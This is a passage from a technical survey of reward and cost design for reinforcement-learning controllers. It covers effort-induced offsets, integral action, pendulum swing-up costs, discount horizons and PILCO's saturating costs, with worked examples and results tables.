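Other designers put both scales into one formula. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) adds two bell-shaped rewards of different widths, one for the early response and one for final accuracy. It also notes that penalizing changes between consecutive actions too heavily leads to large steady-state errors, whatever the shape of the position reward. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) combines squared and absolute error penalties with a bonus of 0.1/(|e|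 + 0.05) once the error falls below 0.05. The bonus rises from 1 at the edge of that band to 2 at the target, and it gets steeper as the error shrinks, whereas a squared penalty gets flatter.

### When stopping short is the best policy

An effort penalty can make an offset optimal, and then better training will not remove it. Suppose the arm's target is halfway between hanging and horizontal. Holding it there takes about 2.8 volts, and letting it sag slightly reduces the voltage. If the arm rests e radians low, the cost per step is

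5e² + r(4 sin(45° − e))²

With an effort weight r of 0.01, the best resting position is 0.9 degrees below the target, and with r at 0.1 it is 8.7 degrees below. These figures ignore discounting, which changes them slightly. When the target is horizontal, though, both effort weights leave the best resting position at or very near horizontal, because gravity's turning effect is greatest there and barely changes when the arm sags a little.

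The squared angle penalty causes the offset here, because the first small movement away from the target adds almost nothing to the penalty, and even a slight reduction in effort makes that movement worthwhile. An absolute angle penalty of 5|e| rises immediately, so for the halfway target the best resting position stays exactly on target until r exceeds about 0.31.

A reward with an effort penalty therefore makes residual errors hard to interpret. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Adviser-Actor-Critic*, attribute steady-state errors in learned control to imprecise neural networks and poor training samples. One of their test machines is a mass on a spring, with a reward that penalises the squared distance from the target, half the squared speed, and 0.1 times the size of the applied force. Holding the mass against a spring of stiffness k takes a constant force, so the resting position with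 the highest reward is 0.05k units short of the target. Part of the error on that machine may come from the reward itself. This doesn't apply to Engel and Babuška's arm, which had no effort penalty, or to the two driving tasks, where a car needs no further command once it reaches its target.

Discounting can also make a bad policy optimal when effort is heavily penalised, but the machine then moves away from its target instead of resting near it, so this doesn't explain the arm's offset. For example, if an error grows by 10% per step without control and the discount factor is 0.8, doing nothing incurs a finite total penalty of about 31 times the initial squared error, because discounting shrinks the penalties faster than they grow. If the penalty on effort is high enough, the best policy hardly acts and the error grows without limit. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted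 LQR*, study this problem and construct nearly optimal controllers that do stabilise the system. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) also notes that a stable solution exists only if the cost function does not discount the future too quickly.

### Adding up past errors

Control engineers usually remove a constant offset with *integral action*, which adds up the error over time and feeds the sum into the command. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot climbing a slope with a controller whose drive force is proportional to its speed error. The robot needs a constant force to counter gravity, but the controller produces force only when there is an error, so the robot climbs too slowly. With integral action, the sum keeps growing while the robot is too slow, until it supplies the whole force and the error can fall to zero.

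Wang and colleagues include the accumulated error in the reward. Summing the error from the start made training very slow, and sometimes it failed to converge, because the large initial error dominated the sum. Their first method starts summing only after the car should have settled, at step 125 in the car-following task and step 30 in the lane change. The second sums from the start but gives early errors little weight. Both methods square the sum and add it to the quadratic cost as a further penalty.

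| Training reward for DDPG | Final error, car following | Final error, lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 270 mm | 23 mm |
| Quadratic, with a sum that starts after settling | 7.3 mm | 0.18 mm |
| Quadratic, with a gradually weighted sum | 9.2 mm | 0.49 mm |
| Absolute value | 2.9 mm | 0.055 mm |

The extra penalty works because it grows the longer an error lasts. Over 100 steps, a constant 27-centimetre error adds up to 27 metres. With the first method's weights, the extra penalty is then 0.02 per step, nearly 200 times the original distance term.

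The absolute-value reward left the smallest errors in both tasks, but it also caused sharp spikes in the rate of change of acceleration and of the wheel angle, probably because it applied the absolute formula to those terms too. An absolute penalty is the same for ten units of change in a single step as for one unit in each of ten steps, so it does not favor spreading the change out. A squared penalty is ten times larger for the sudden change. Wang and colleagues recommend the quadratic reward with a sum because it avoids the spikes, although their tables give one result per method and no spread across training runs. They did not test an absolute penalty on distance alone, with squared penalties on the commands.

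Including accumulated error in the reward affects training but does not give the finished controller integral action. The car-following policy observes the spacing error, the speed difference and its own acceleration, but not the accumulated error. If the road began to slope upwards after training, the policy would have no accumulating term to compensate. *Model-assisted Reinforcement Learning of a Quadrotor* (2023) also used a cumulative error in its reward, and found that older errors had to fade from the sum to prevent strong oscillations.

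The alternative is to make the sum part of the controller. Weber and colleagues gave the policy a second output, kept a running total of that output, and added the total to the command. In the grid's steady-state test, this lowered the best controller's mean root error from 0.0528 to 0.0273, slightly below that of the conventional controller. However, the running total made training less reliable, and in the motor task the median controller was a little worse with it than without it.

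Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, worked on a tokamak, a fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They let the policy observe both the error and its running sum, which substantially reduced the long-term error in the plasma current. For the plasma's shape, they changed the reward instead, and report accuracy gains of up to 65% in simulation. Chen and colleagues left the trained policy unchanged and gave it a false target, which a conventional controller with integral action kept adjusting. In their test on a real quadcopter, it reached a requested 5-degree roll only with the false target.

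Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) ran the broadest recent test of a quadratic cost in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*. They trained four algorithms with a discount factor of 0.99 and included the accumulated error in both the observations and the squared cost. The tasks were to control a chemical reactor, two masses joined by a spring, the heading of an underwater vehicle and the altitude of a small drone. All four algorithms had a steady-state error of 0.00, to two decimals, in every task under normal conditions, and again on the real drone. This was true even for the reactor, which needs a constant input at its target, although the cost penalises that input. Squared costs and discounting evidently do not always leave a visible offset. It is unclear how much the accumulated error contributed to this result, because the study did not train the same algorithms without it.

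*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) adds the same running sum to both an LQR controller and a learned one, because simplified models, differences between training and operation, and slow drift can leave either with a constant offset.

Integral action can fail when an actuator reaches its limit. The sum of past errors keeps growing even though the command can't, and the controller overshoots while the sum comes back down. This problem is called *windup*. In a harder test of the underwater vehicle, Agyei and colleagues combined rudder limits with dynamics missing from the model. The linear controller with integral action oscillated without bound. The four learned policies settled with errors of 0.04 to 0.10 on a commanded change of 10, although their training had not included those conditions.

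## Manoeuvres that must first move away from the target

The machines in the earlier examples could travel straight to their targets. Some tasks require the machine to move away from the target first, and an objective based on distance penalises this necessary move. The standard example is a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly.

### Swinging up a pendulum

Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* is a simulated task in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test problems for reinforcement learning. A motor at the pivot must swing a rod upright and keep it there. The reward is quadratic, where θ is the angle from upright, ω the angular velocity and u the torque:

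reward = −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²)

The motor's torque cannot exceed 2 newton-metres, and an episode lasts 200 steps, or 10 seconds. The motor is too weak to lift the rod directly. According to the equation of motion in a CoCalc tutorial, gravity can accelerate the rod by up to 15 radians per second squared and the motor by only 6, so a steady push can hold the rod no more than 24 degrees from hanging.

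To get higher, the motor must build up energy over several swings. A push in the direction of motion always adds energy, so the motor should push whichever way the rod is moving. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) used a language model to search for control programs, and the best swing-up program it found follows this rule until the rod is nearly upright. According to *On the Nonsmooth Geometry and Neural Approximation of the Optimal Value Function* (2023), the classical solution also adds energy first, then switches to an LQR controller near the top.

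The table shows one such swing-up, simulated with Gymnasium's equations. The last two columns give the velocity penalty at the standard weight of 0.1 and at a weight of 1.

| Moment | Time | Angle from upright | Speed (rad/s) | Angle penalty | Velocity penalty, weight 0.1 | Velocity penalty, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging at rest | 0 s | 180° | 0 | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| End of first swing | 0.85 s | 131° | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |
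| Near the bottom | 1.15 s | 178° | 4.3 | 9.6 | 1.8 | 18 |
| End of second swing | 1.95 s | 57° | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near the bottom again | 2.40 s | 179° | 7.8 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 60 |
| Approaching upright | 3.15 s | 10° | 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The rod gets closer to its target twice, and each time the motor drives it back down to the farthest possible point. At 2.4 seconds, just before the successful swing, the penalty is higher than it was at the start.

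### When staying down costs less

A rod hanging still receives a penalty of π², or about 9.9, at every step. To coast from the bottom to the top, the rod needs a squared angular velocity of 60 at the bottom, which adds 6 to that step's penalty at the standard velocity weight of 0.1 and 60 at a weight of 1.

A controller that never swings the rod up can still do better than letting it hang still. Leaning the rod 24 degrees towards the target and holding it there lowers the cost to 7.5 per step. The next table compares the total costs of hanging, leaning and the swing-up above. The leaning column uses a velocity weight of 1, and the standard weight would lower its figures by at most 7.

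| Discounting | Hanging | Leaning | Swing-up, weight 0.1 | Swing-up, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 200 steps | 1,974 | 1,513 | 369 | 1,093 |
| γ = 0.99 | 987 | 766 | 287 | 765 |
| γ = 0.97 | 329 | 267 | 190 | 407 |
| γ = 0.9 | 99 | 89 | 80 | 105 |

At the standard velocity weight, the swing-up has the lowest cost in every row. At a weight of 1, it is clearly better than leaning only when there is no discounting, and with γ at 0.97 it has a higher cost than hanging still. Above a weight of about 1.5, leaning has a lower cost than the swing-up even over 200 undiscounted steps. These figures are for one swing-up, and a gentler one would have a lower cost at the higher weight. For example, if the motor keeps pushing during the final rise, an ω² of about 25 at the bottom is enough to complete the swing-up.

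A very short horizon can reverse the ranking even at the standard weight. At the end of the first swing, the rod has risen 49 degrees and is about to fall. The motor can push it downwards to gain speed, or keep pushing towards the target, which only slows the fall and leaves the rod rocking between 0 and 49 degrees from hanging. With γ at 0.9, the total discounted penalty from that moment is 64 for pushing downwards and 68 for pushing towards the target. With γ at 0.8, the totals are 34 and 30, so pushing towards the target ranks higher.

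Learning algorithms routinely solve the Gymnasium task, so a squared angle error does not prevent swing-up. Its episodes start at random angles, which helps because the learner sees the top of the swing early in training. In *Reinforcement learning for port-Hamiltonian systems* (2012), every trial started with the pendulum hanging. The controller learned to swing back once before rising, but its learned energy function also had false minima, which the paper attributes to attempts to reach the top in a single swing.

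Penalising speed can also make a policy brake too soon. *Predictive Coding for Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2019) found this when it rewarded closeness to the goal in the original state space, where speed counts towards the distance. Designers often keep the velocity weight small. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021), for instance, set it to a hundredth of the angle weight.

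### Leaving velocity out of the reward

If a velocity penalty can discourage swing-up, a designer might remove it, but the rod might then swing past the top instead of stopping there. Yisheng Zhang, Tao Wang and Sicun Gao test this in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* and conclude that reinforcement learning does not need the penalty, although some older methods do.

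The first experiments used trajectory optimisation, which uses a model to calculate a single sequence of commands in advance. The machines were two-link pendulums with a single motor, at the elbow in the Acrobot and at the shoulder in the Pendubot. The reward penalised the squared angles of both links, plus β times their squared speeds. It did not penalise effort, but torque was limited. The measure of success was the *stable dwell*, the longest unbroken time that the machine stayed near upright and nearly still.

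Without a velocity penalty, the Acrobot's mean dwell was 1.41 seconds. Moderate values of β raised it to between 3.2 and 3.4 seconds. The Pendubot had almost no dwell at β = 0 and reached 3.8 seconds near β = 2. In both cases, a large enough β reduced the dwell to nearly zero.

Zhang, Wang and Gao attribute the poor results at β = 0 to the solver, which uses the curvature of the cost to choose its steps. Without a velocity term, the cost is flat in some directions, so the solver may not find a well-defined step. This explanation may be incomplete, because the equations of motion tie velocities to positions. In a simple discretisation, changing any velocity except the last also changes a later position, which the cost penalises.

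The reinforcement learning experiments used seven tasks in Isaac Lab, a robot simulator. Policies were trained with PPO, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected, and each setting was repeated with five random seeds. Success required low speed as well as the right position, so a policy could not succeed by passing through the target quickly. The table gives the results with no velocity penalty, and its last column gives the results when the policy also could not observe velocity.

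| Task | Success rate | Mean dwell | Mean dwell without velocity observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 100% | 8.13 s | – |
| Pendubot | 97.3% | 7.00 s | 0.0002 s |
| Cartpole | 100% | 7.81 s | 0.63 s |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 100% | 8.88 s | 0.017 s |
| Quadcopter | 89.4% | 10.09 s | 0 s |
| Franka robot arm | 87.0% | 14.86 s | 11.54 s |
| Humanoid | 99.7% | 6.74 s | 5.28 s |

All seven tasks succeeded without a velocity penalty. At the largest penalty weight β tested, the Acrobot and the double pendulum never succeeded, the Franka arm's dwell time fell to 1.46 seconds, and the humanoid's fell to 0.09 seconds.

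The LQR law for the point mass braked without a velocity penalty, and a learned policy can do the same. Zhang, Wang and Gao illustrate this with a point mass that moves by its velocity v at each step, while its command a changes the velocity. The reward is −q², where q is the position relative to the target. The best command is

a = −q − 2v

If the mass starts at −4 with a velocity of 1, the first command is 2, which leaves it at −3 with a velocity of 3. The next command, −3, brakes the mass while it is still short of the target, and it arrives at 0 with a velocity of 0.

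The same example shows why the policy must observe velocity. At position −3, the best command is −3 if the velocity is 3 and +3 if the velocity is 0. A policy that receives only the position has to give the same command in both cases.

The paper's theorem generalises this point. It assumes that, near the target, no velocity-dependent force outside the policy removes energy from the machine, and that some policy that observes the full state can stabilise it. No smooth, memoryless policy that observes only positions can then make the machine settle at the target. Such a policy can act like a spring but can't damp the motion. In the experiment, the double pendulum without velocity observations still reached the success region in 99.5% of trials, but stayed there for less than a fiftieth of a second. The Franka arm and the humanoid lost much less because they don't meet the first assumption.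 The arm has a lower-level controller that damps its joints, and the humanoid's contact with the ground absorbs energy.

### Limits of the result

The position rewards in the seven tasks are bounded, unlike a squared distance. The pendulum tasks penalise 1 − cos θ, and the quadcopter's reward levels off as its distance from the target grows. For a pendulum, the cosine and squared-angle penalties differ mostly in shape, since a squared angle cannot exceed π² either. The cosine is flat when the rod hangs straight down, so leaning by 24 degrees reduces the penalty by only 4%, compared with 24% for the squared angle. This makes leaning less attractive relative to a full swing-up. PILCO, a learning method covered in the next section, also used a cost that levels off for swing-up. The quadcopter result is weaker evidence about squared distance, because that penalty would grow without limit.

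The reward must also cover every position that matters. The Franka arm has seven joints, so its elbow can move while its hand stays in place. When the reward specified only the hand's position and orientation, the arm reached the target but kept moving, and met the joint-speed requirement 8.8% of the time. Rewarding the full posture raised this to 75.9%. Adding a small velocity penalty (β = 0.001) instead raised it to 77.5%, with a dwell of 15.13 seconds. A small velocity penalty is therefore useful when the position reward leaves some motion unpenalised.

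Zhang, Wang and Gao also tested *reward clipping*, here a cap on the squared-speed term. In single training runs with β = 1, a cap of 4 raised the Pendubot's dwell from 0.018 to 5.72 seconds and the Franka arm's from 0.008 to 9.46 seconds. They argue that without the cap, a few very fast movements produce huge penalties that dominate the critic's training. For the Pendubot, the cap cut the critic's mean squared error from about 26 million to about 1,000.

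However, the cap also changes which behaviour earns the most reward. A Pendubot has to move fast to swing up, so staying down may earn more than swinging up under the uncapped reward, as it can under the Gymnasium reward at a velocity weight of 1. The Franka arm does not have to move fast, and a rough calculation suggests that if every joint is one radian from its target, approaching at half a radian per second reduces posture penalties by about twice as much as it increases velocity penalties. Training failure is therefore a more convincing explanation for the arm than for the Pendubot.

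The conclusions apply only to simulated stabilisation and target-reaching tasks, and to PPO policies without memory. A policy with memory could estimate velocity from successive positions. Training ran for about 2.5 million simulated steps before each policy update, so the results do not show how well the approach works with little data.

### How far ahead the controller must look

The effect of discounting on the pendulum is an instance of a more general condition. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, consider costs that penalise distance from a target and ask how large γ must be for the best policy to reach it. Let V be the total discounted cost from the current state. By definition, V equals the current cost plus γ times the next state's V, so

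V(next) − V(now) = [(1 − γ)V(now) − current cost] / γ

If V falls at every step, the machine reaches its target. V falls at any step where it is less than 1/(1 − γ) times the current cost. A machine that must pass through high-cost states on its way to the target therefore needs a γ close to 1.

For the pendulum, the condition is hardest to meet when the rod pauses at the end of the second swing. The rod is only 57 degrees from upright and the current cost is 1, but the rest of the swing-up costs 121 because the rod must first fall through the bottom again. The condition therefore requires γ to be above 0.992. With a velocity weight of 1, the remaining cost is 633 and the threshold rises to 0.998. A smaller γ may still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary for success.

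A large γ tends to slow learning. *Robust Machine Learning for the Control of Real-world Robotic Systems* (Westenbroek, 2023) reports an example with a simulated pendulum. With a standard distance cost, tightening the torque limit from 20 to 4 raised the training needed for a stabilising policy from 92 to 389 iterations. Adding a term that rewarded reductions in an energy-like function (a *control Lyapunov function*) cut these figures to 5 and 198. The function had been designed for a pendulum that could swing straight up, so it was a poorer guide when the motor was weak.

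An estimate of total future cost is a better guide, since it already accounts for the necessary detours. Westenbroek and colleagues trained a swing-up policy for a cart and pole in simulation with γ at 0.999, and the policy failed on the real machine. They then used the simulation's learned estimate of V as the energy-like function and trained a correction on the real machine with γ at 0. The corrected policy swung the pole up after one 10-second trial. In a separate simulation, this method failed when they halved the pole's length and mass, probably because the estimate no longer suited the altered system.

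### Choosing which outputs to penalise

The required horizon also depends on which quantities the cost penalises. Westenbroek calls these quantities outputs and studies costs of the form y² + εu², where y is the output, u the command and ε the effort weight. The main issue is what the rest of the machine does while the controller holds the output at zero. The system is *minimum-phase* if the rest settles by itself and *non-minimum-phase* if it moves further and further away.

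A broom balanced on a palm is non-minimum-phase if the objective penalises only the hand's position. Holding the hand still at its target lets the broom fall. To carry the broom to the right, the hand must first move left so that the broom tips to the right, and then follow it. If a controller predicts only a moment ahead, its predictions include the hand's initial move away from the target but not the later move towards it.

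One of Westenbroek's examples makes the effect easy to calculate:

y′ = −2y + z + u

z′ = −10y + z

y′ and z′ are the rates of change of y and z, and the cost does not penalise z. With no command, both variables decay to zero. If the controller holds y at zero, z′ equals z, so z grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second, and the controller must offset the growing z with an ever larger command.

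Suppose z starts at 1 and ε is 0.001. To bring z back to zero, the controller must let y rise for a while, which incurs a total penalty of about 0.02. Holding y at zero incurs a smaller penalty for roughly the first 2 seconds, so a controller with a shorter horizon will hold y at zero and destabilise a system that would have settled on its own. If ε is lowered to one millionth, the penalty on the growing command stays small for longer, and the controller must look more than 5 seconds ahead to avoid this mistake.

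Westenbroek proves that this contrast holds more widely for controllers that plan over a fixed horizon. Any horizon is long enough for a minimum-phase output if ε is sufficiently small, whereas a small enough ε makes any fixed horizon fail for a non-minimum-phase output. If the machine is also thoroughly unstable without control, the horizon must exceed some minimum whatever the value of ε. The proofs assume unlimited commands and a particular structure in the equations of motion, and they don't cover reinforcement learning.

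Westenbroek therefore tested reinforcement learning in simulation, using soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm. A motor turned an arm through a flexible joint, and the cost penalised either the arm's angle or the motor's. Without friction, holding the motor still leaves the arm swinging indefinitely, and Westenbroek classes the motor's angle as a non-minimum-phase output. With the cost on that angle, the algorithm struggled to stabilise the arm at every ε he tried. When the cost penalised the arm's angle instead, it learned quickly at small values of ε and struggled at large ones. With friction, the swinging dies out by itself, and the algorithm learned reliably with either output.

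He ran the same kind of test on a pendulum, penalising only its angle and the torque. Without a torque limit, learning was fast when ε was small. Tighter limits slowed it. With tight limits and a larger ε, the learned policies pumped the pendulum several times before swinging it up, although the cost had no term rewarding speed or energy.

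## Costs that level off far from the target

In the Gymnasium swing-up, the rod's last fall through the bottom raised the squared-angle penalty from 1.0 to 9.8. A *saturating cost* grows near the target and levels off far from it, so moving even farther away adds very little. With the saturating cost defined below and a width of 0.5 radians, the same fall raises the cost from 0.86 to 1.00, and the earlier fall from 131 degrees raises it by less than 0.0001. The drawback is that a first approach from far away lowers the cost just as little.

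### The shape of the curve

The best-known saturating cost belongs to PILCO, a learning method for robots. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, write it as

cost = 1 − exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the target and σ is the width of the curve, in the same unit. The cost is 0 at the target and never exceeds 1. Near the target it is still approximately quadratic, d²/(2σ²). The table compares this cost with d² for σ = 0.5.

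| Distance | Saturating cost | Its slope | Squared cost | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.21 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 4 | 4 |

The slope of the saturating cost peaks at a distance of σ from the target and then falls toward zero. Moving from 2 units away to 1.9 lowers the squared cost by 0.39 but the saturating cost by only 0.0004.

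Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, describe the curve as a smooth version of a cost that is 0 inside a target area and 1 outside it. Added up over time, a cost like that counts the steps spent outside the area, so a narrow saturating cost mostly rewards arriving early. (Their 2011 formula leaves out the 2 under d², which makes the curve narrower by a factor of √2 for the same σ. Published widths are therefore not always comparable.)

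A saturating cost is as flat near the target as any quadratic cost, so small errors still barely affect the return. However, they make up a larger part of the total cost because the penalty for large errors is capped. In the earlier example of 10 steps at 1 unit from the target and 90 at 0.1, the 90 steps' share of the total rises from 8% under a squared cost to 17% under the saturating cost with σ at 0.5, 41% with σ at 0.25, and 78% with σ at 0.1.

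### Planning with an uncertain model

PILCO, short for "probabilistic inference for learning control", learns from very little practice by building a model of the machine and improving the policy inside the model. It first applies random commands and records what happens, then fits a *Gaussian process* to the data. This statistical model predicts the next change in the state and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is small near recorded data and large elsewhere.

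To evaluate a policy, PILCO predicts the state one step ahead, feeds the prediction and its uncertainty back into the model, and repeats this up to a set horizon (2.5 seconds in the pendulum tasks). At each step it approximates the possible states with a bell curve. It adds up the expected costs, calculates how the total changes with each policy parameter, and adjusts the parameters to lower the total. When the policy stops improving, PILCO runs it once on the machine, adds the new data to the model and starts again.

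The cost penalises only distance, not velocity or effort. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen rely on the penalty for overshooting to make the machine brake, as it did for the point mass. The policy's formula keeps the commands within the motor's limits.

They reject the usual quadratic cost because, they write, it tends to focus attention on the worst deviation along a predicted trajectory. This makes the calculated policy improvements less useful early in learning, when the predictions are very uncertain.

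Suppose the model predicts the state at two moments. Both predictions have a mean half a unit from the target, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for the earlier one and 3 for the later one. The expected squared cost is the squared distance from the mean to the target plus the variance, which gives 0.26 for the earlier moment and 9.25 for the later one. The later prediction therefore makes up 97% of the total. Reducing its standard deviation from 3 to 2.9 lowers the cost by 0.59, more than twice the entire cost of the earlier moment. An optimiser would therefore work mainly on a part of the motion that the model can barely predict.

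With the saturating cost and σ = 0.5, the two moments have costs of 0.39 and 0.84. The later moment still has the higher cost, but reducing its standard deviation to 2.9 lowers that cost by only 0.005.

### How uncertainty can lower the expected cost

For a state with mean distance m from the target and standard deviation s, in one dimension, the expected saturating cost has an exact formula:

expected cost = 1 − [σ/√(σ² + s²)] · exp(−m²/2(σ² + s²))

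The next table evaluates it for σ = 0.5.

| Mean distance | Standard deviation | Expected saturating cost | Expected squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |

At the target, more uncertainty raises both costs. Two units from the target, it raises the squared cost from 4.01 to 5 but lowers the saturating cost from about 1.00 to 0.91. The saturating cost is already near its maximum at that distance, so landing further out adds almost nothing to it, while landing near the target lowers it a lot. A wider spread makes landing near the target more likely.

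Within a distance σ of the target, the cost curve bends upwards, so an error that varies slightly has a higher average cost than a steady one. Beyond σ, the curve bends downwards, and a slight variation lowers the average cost. More spread lowers it further only up to a point. Two units from the target, the expected cost is lowest, at about 0.85, when the standard deviation is 1.9.

A cost that levels off far from the target makes PILCO explore without an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying unfamiliar actions. Early in learning, most of the model's data show the pendulum near the bottom. If a policy repeats familiar motions, the model predicts failure with confidence, and the expected cost is near 1 at every step. If a policy leads into unfamiliar states, the prediction is wide and partly overlaps the target, so the expected cost is lower and the optimiser selects that policy. If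 the attempt fails, the new data narrow the prediction and raise that policy's expected cost, so the optimiser selects a different one. Once the predictions are close to the target, uncertainty raises the expected cost, and the optimiser favours motions that the model can predict reliably.

Uncertainty also gives the optimiser a steeper slope far from the target. If the predicted state is 2 units from the target with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the mean closer lowers the expected cost at a rate of 0.003 per unit. With a standard deviation of 1, the rate is 0.14, about 42 times higher.

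PILCO treats uncertainty about its model as random noise in the machine, so the calculation does not distinguish gambles that would improve the model from those that would not. Being 2 units from the target for certain has a saturating cost of 0.9997, while an even chance of being at the target or 4 units away has an expected cost of 0.5. The squared cost reverses this ranking, with values of 4 and 8. The right ranking depends on the task. If there is a wall 4 units away, the designer should probably prefer the squared cost's ranking or add the wall to the cost. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen also describe an optional term that adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its expected value. A negative multiple encourages more exploration, while a positive one makes the cost *risk-sensitive*, meaning that it penalizes uncertain outcomes.

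### PILCO's results

The main tests were swing-up tasks, and all of them used the saturating cost together with the probabilistic model. In the simulated cart-pole task, a cart must swing up a half-metre pole and balance it in the middle of the track. Deisenroth and colleagues repeated the learning from eight random starts and tested each policy 20 times. After 15 to 20 seconds of practice, about 95% of the tests succeeded. A simulated double pendulum with two motors reached about the same rate after roughly 50 seconds. On a real cart-pole, PILCO learned the task in 17.5 seconds of practice. Deisenroth and Rasmussen also report that it took 20 to 30 trials, or 60 to 90 seconds, to learn to swing up a double pendulum attached to a cart.

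On the cart-pole, PILCO was at least ten times faster than any earlier method in the comparison. The cost function is unlikely to explain this advantage, because the earlier methods that did not discretize the state space used similar cost functions. Neither paper reports running PILCO with a quadratic cost, so the results do not isolate the effect of saturation.

Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen isolated the effect of the model's uncertainty by running the cart-pole task with the same kind of model but discarding its uncertainty when making long-term predictions. The success rate fell from 94.52% to 0%. They explain that the predictions then become essentially arbitrary and stay far from the target, where the policy receives no useful slope. This supports the calculation above. A narrow saturating cost depends on uncertainty to spread its slope over a wider area, and without that uncertainty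 the optimiser can have no useful slope to follow.

### Two widths in MC-PILCO

A later variant shows how much the width matters. Amadio, Dalla Libera and colleagues, in *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application*, replaced PILCO's bell-curve predictions with 400 simulated samples, or particles, that each follow a possible future. They call the method MC-PILCO, for Monte Carlo. Their cost for the cart-pole is

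cost = 1 − exp(−(angle error/l_θ)² − (cart position/l_p)²)

The lengths l_θ and l_p set the width of the cost for the pole's angle and the cart's position. The experiment compared a wide cost (3 radians and 1 metre) with a narrow one (0.75 radians and 0.25 metres) and kept everything else the same. Each version ran 50 times in simulation with different random seeds, and each run had five three-second trials. A trial succeeded if the cart stayed within 10 centimetres of the centre and the pole within 10 degrees of upright throughout the last second.

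| Cost | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0% | 2% | 30% | 68% | 74% |
| Wide | 0% | 12% | 50% | 72% | 82% |

The final difference, 41 successful runs against 37, could easily be chance. The difference after three trials is more convincing, and so is the difference in the quality of the motion. Most runs with the wide cost found the best swing-up, in which the pole swings only once before rising, while none of the runs with the narrow cost found it.

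Amadio and colleagues suggest that the optimiser gets stuck because the narrow cost has almost no slope when the policy is far from a good one. The formula supports this. The table gives the slope per radian of angle error, with the cart at the centre of the track.

| Pole angle from upright | Slope, wide cost | Slope, narrow cost |
|---|---|---|
| 180° (hanging) | 0.23 | 0.0000003 |
| 90° | 0.27 | 0.07 |
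| 10° | 0.04 | 0.59 |

When the pole hangs down, the wide cost is nearly a million times steeper than the narrow one. Near upright, the narrow cost is about 15 times steeper, yet balancing was no more accurate with it. Among the successful runs, the average angle error was 0.013 radians with either cost, and the average position error was 1.8 centimetres with the narrow cost and 2.0 with the wide one.

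The experiment tested two widths of a saturating cost but no quadratic cost, so it gives no direct evidence that saturation helps. If anything, it is evidence against saturation for the angle. The wide cost keeps rising until the pole hangs straight down, where it is only 0.67, so for angles it is more like a squared cost than the narrow one is.

The original PILCO used a width of 0.25 metres, and its hanging pole tip is 1 metre from the target. That is four widths away, as in the example with σ = 0.5 and a distance of 2, yet Deisenroth and colleagues had no trouble with it. Amadio and colleagues think the difference may come from PILCO's exact calculation of the slope or from its different optimiser. Averaging over particles gives, in principle, the same slope as averaging over a bell curve, but the estimate will be noisy if only a few of the 400 particles come near the target, because those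 few determine it.

Other changes mattered more than the width. Amadio and colleagues added *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the policy during optimisation and so helps the optimiser escape poor solutions. With dropout, all 50 runs with the wide cost succeeded. In the same test, the original PILCO succeeded in 42% of runs, compared with the 95% that its creators reported. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the test had measurement noise, a shorter control step and a different definition of success.

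Turcato, Calì and colleagues (2025), in *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used MC-PILCO in a robot control competition that the method had already won twice. The controller had to bring two machines, the Pendubot and the Acrobot, upright from any starting angles. The cost again leveled off far from the target and had no velocity term. The score measured how long the simulated machine stayed upright during a minute of random resets.

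| Controller | Pendubot | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| MC-PILCO, starting states widened gradually | 0.468 | 0.292 |
| MC-PILCO, full range of starting states throughout | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Time-varying LQR | 0.094 | 0.073 |

The two MC-PILCO controllers were trained differently. The better one first learned to swing up from the hanging position and only later trained from other angles. This training order raised the Pendubot's score more than fourfold, a gain the cost function cannot explain. With the standard training, a saturating cost barely improved on the Pendubot's LQR baseline. On the Acrobot, the learned policy handled only the swing-up, and an LQR controller took over near the top, where a quadratic cost works well.

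### Bounded costs that stay steep at the target

PILCO's curve is flat at both ends. A designer who wants a bounded cost without the flat bottom can use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1. Sharma, Poddar and Sujit (2021), in *A Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach To Maneuver A Quadrotor*, used it to train a simulated four-rotor drone to keep flying after one rotor stops. The position penalty is

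10 · tanh(0.2 · distance)

with the distance in metres. They chose tanh because it grows quickly near the goal, which gives the policy a strong incentive to remove small errors, and because it penalises all large errors about equally. Near the goal it behaves like an absolute-value penalty of 2 per metre.

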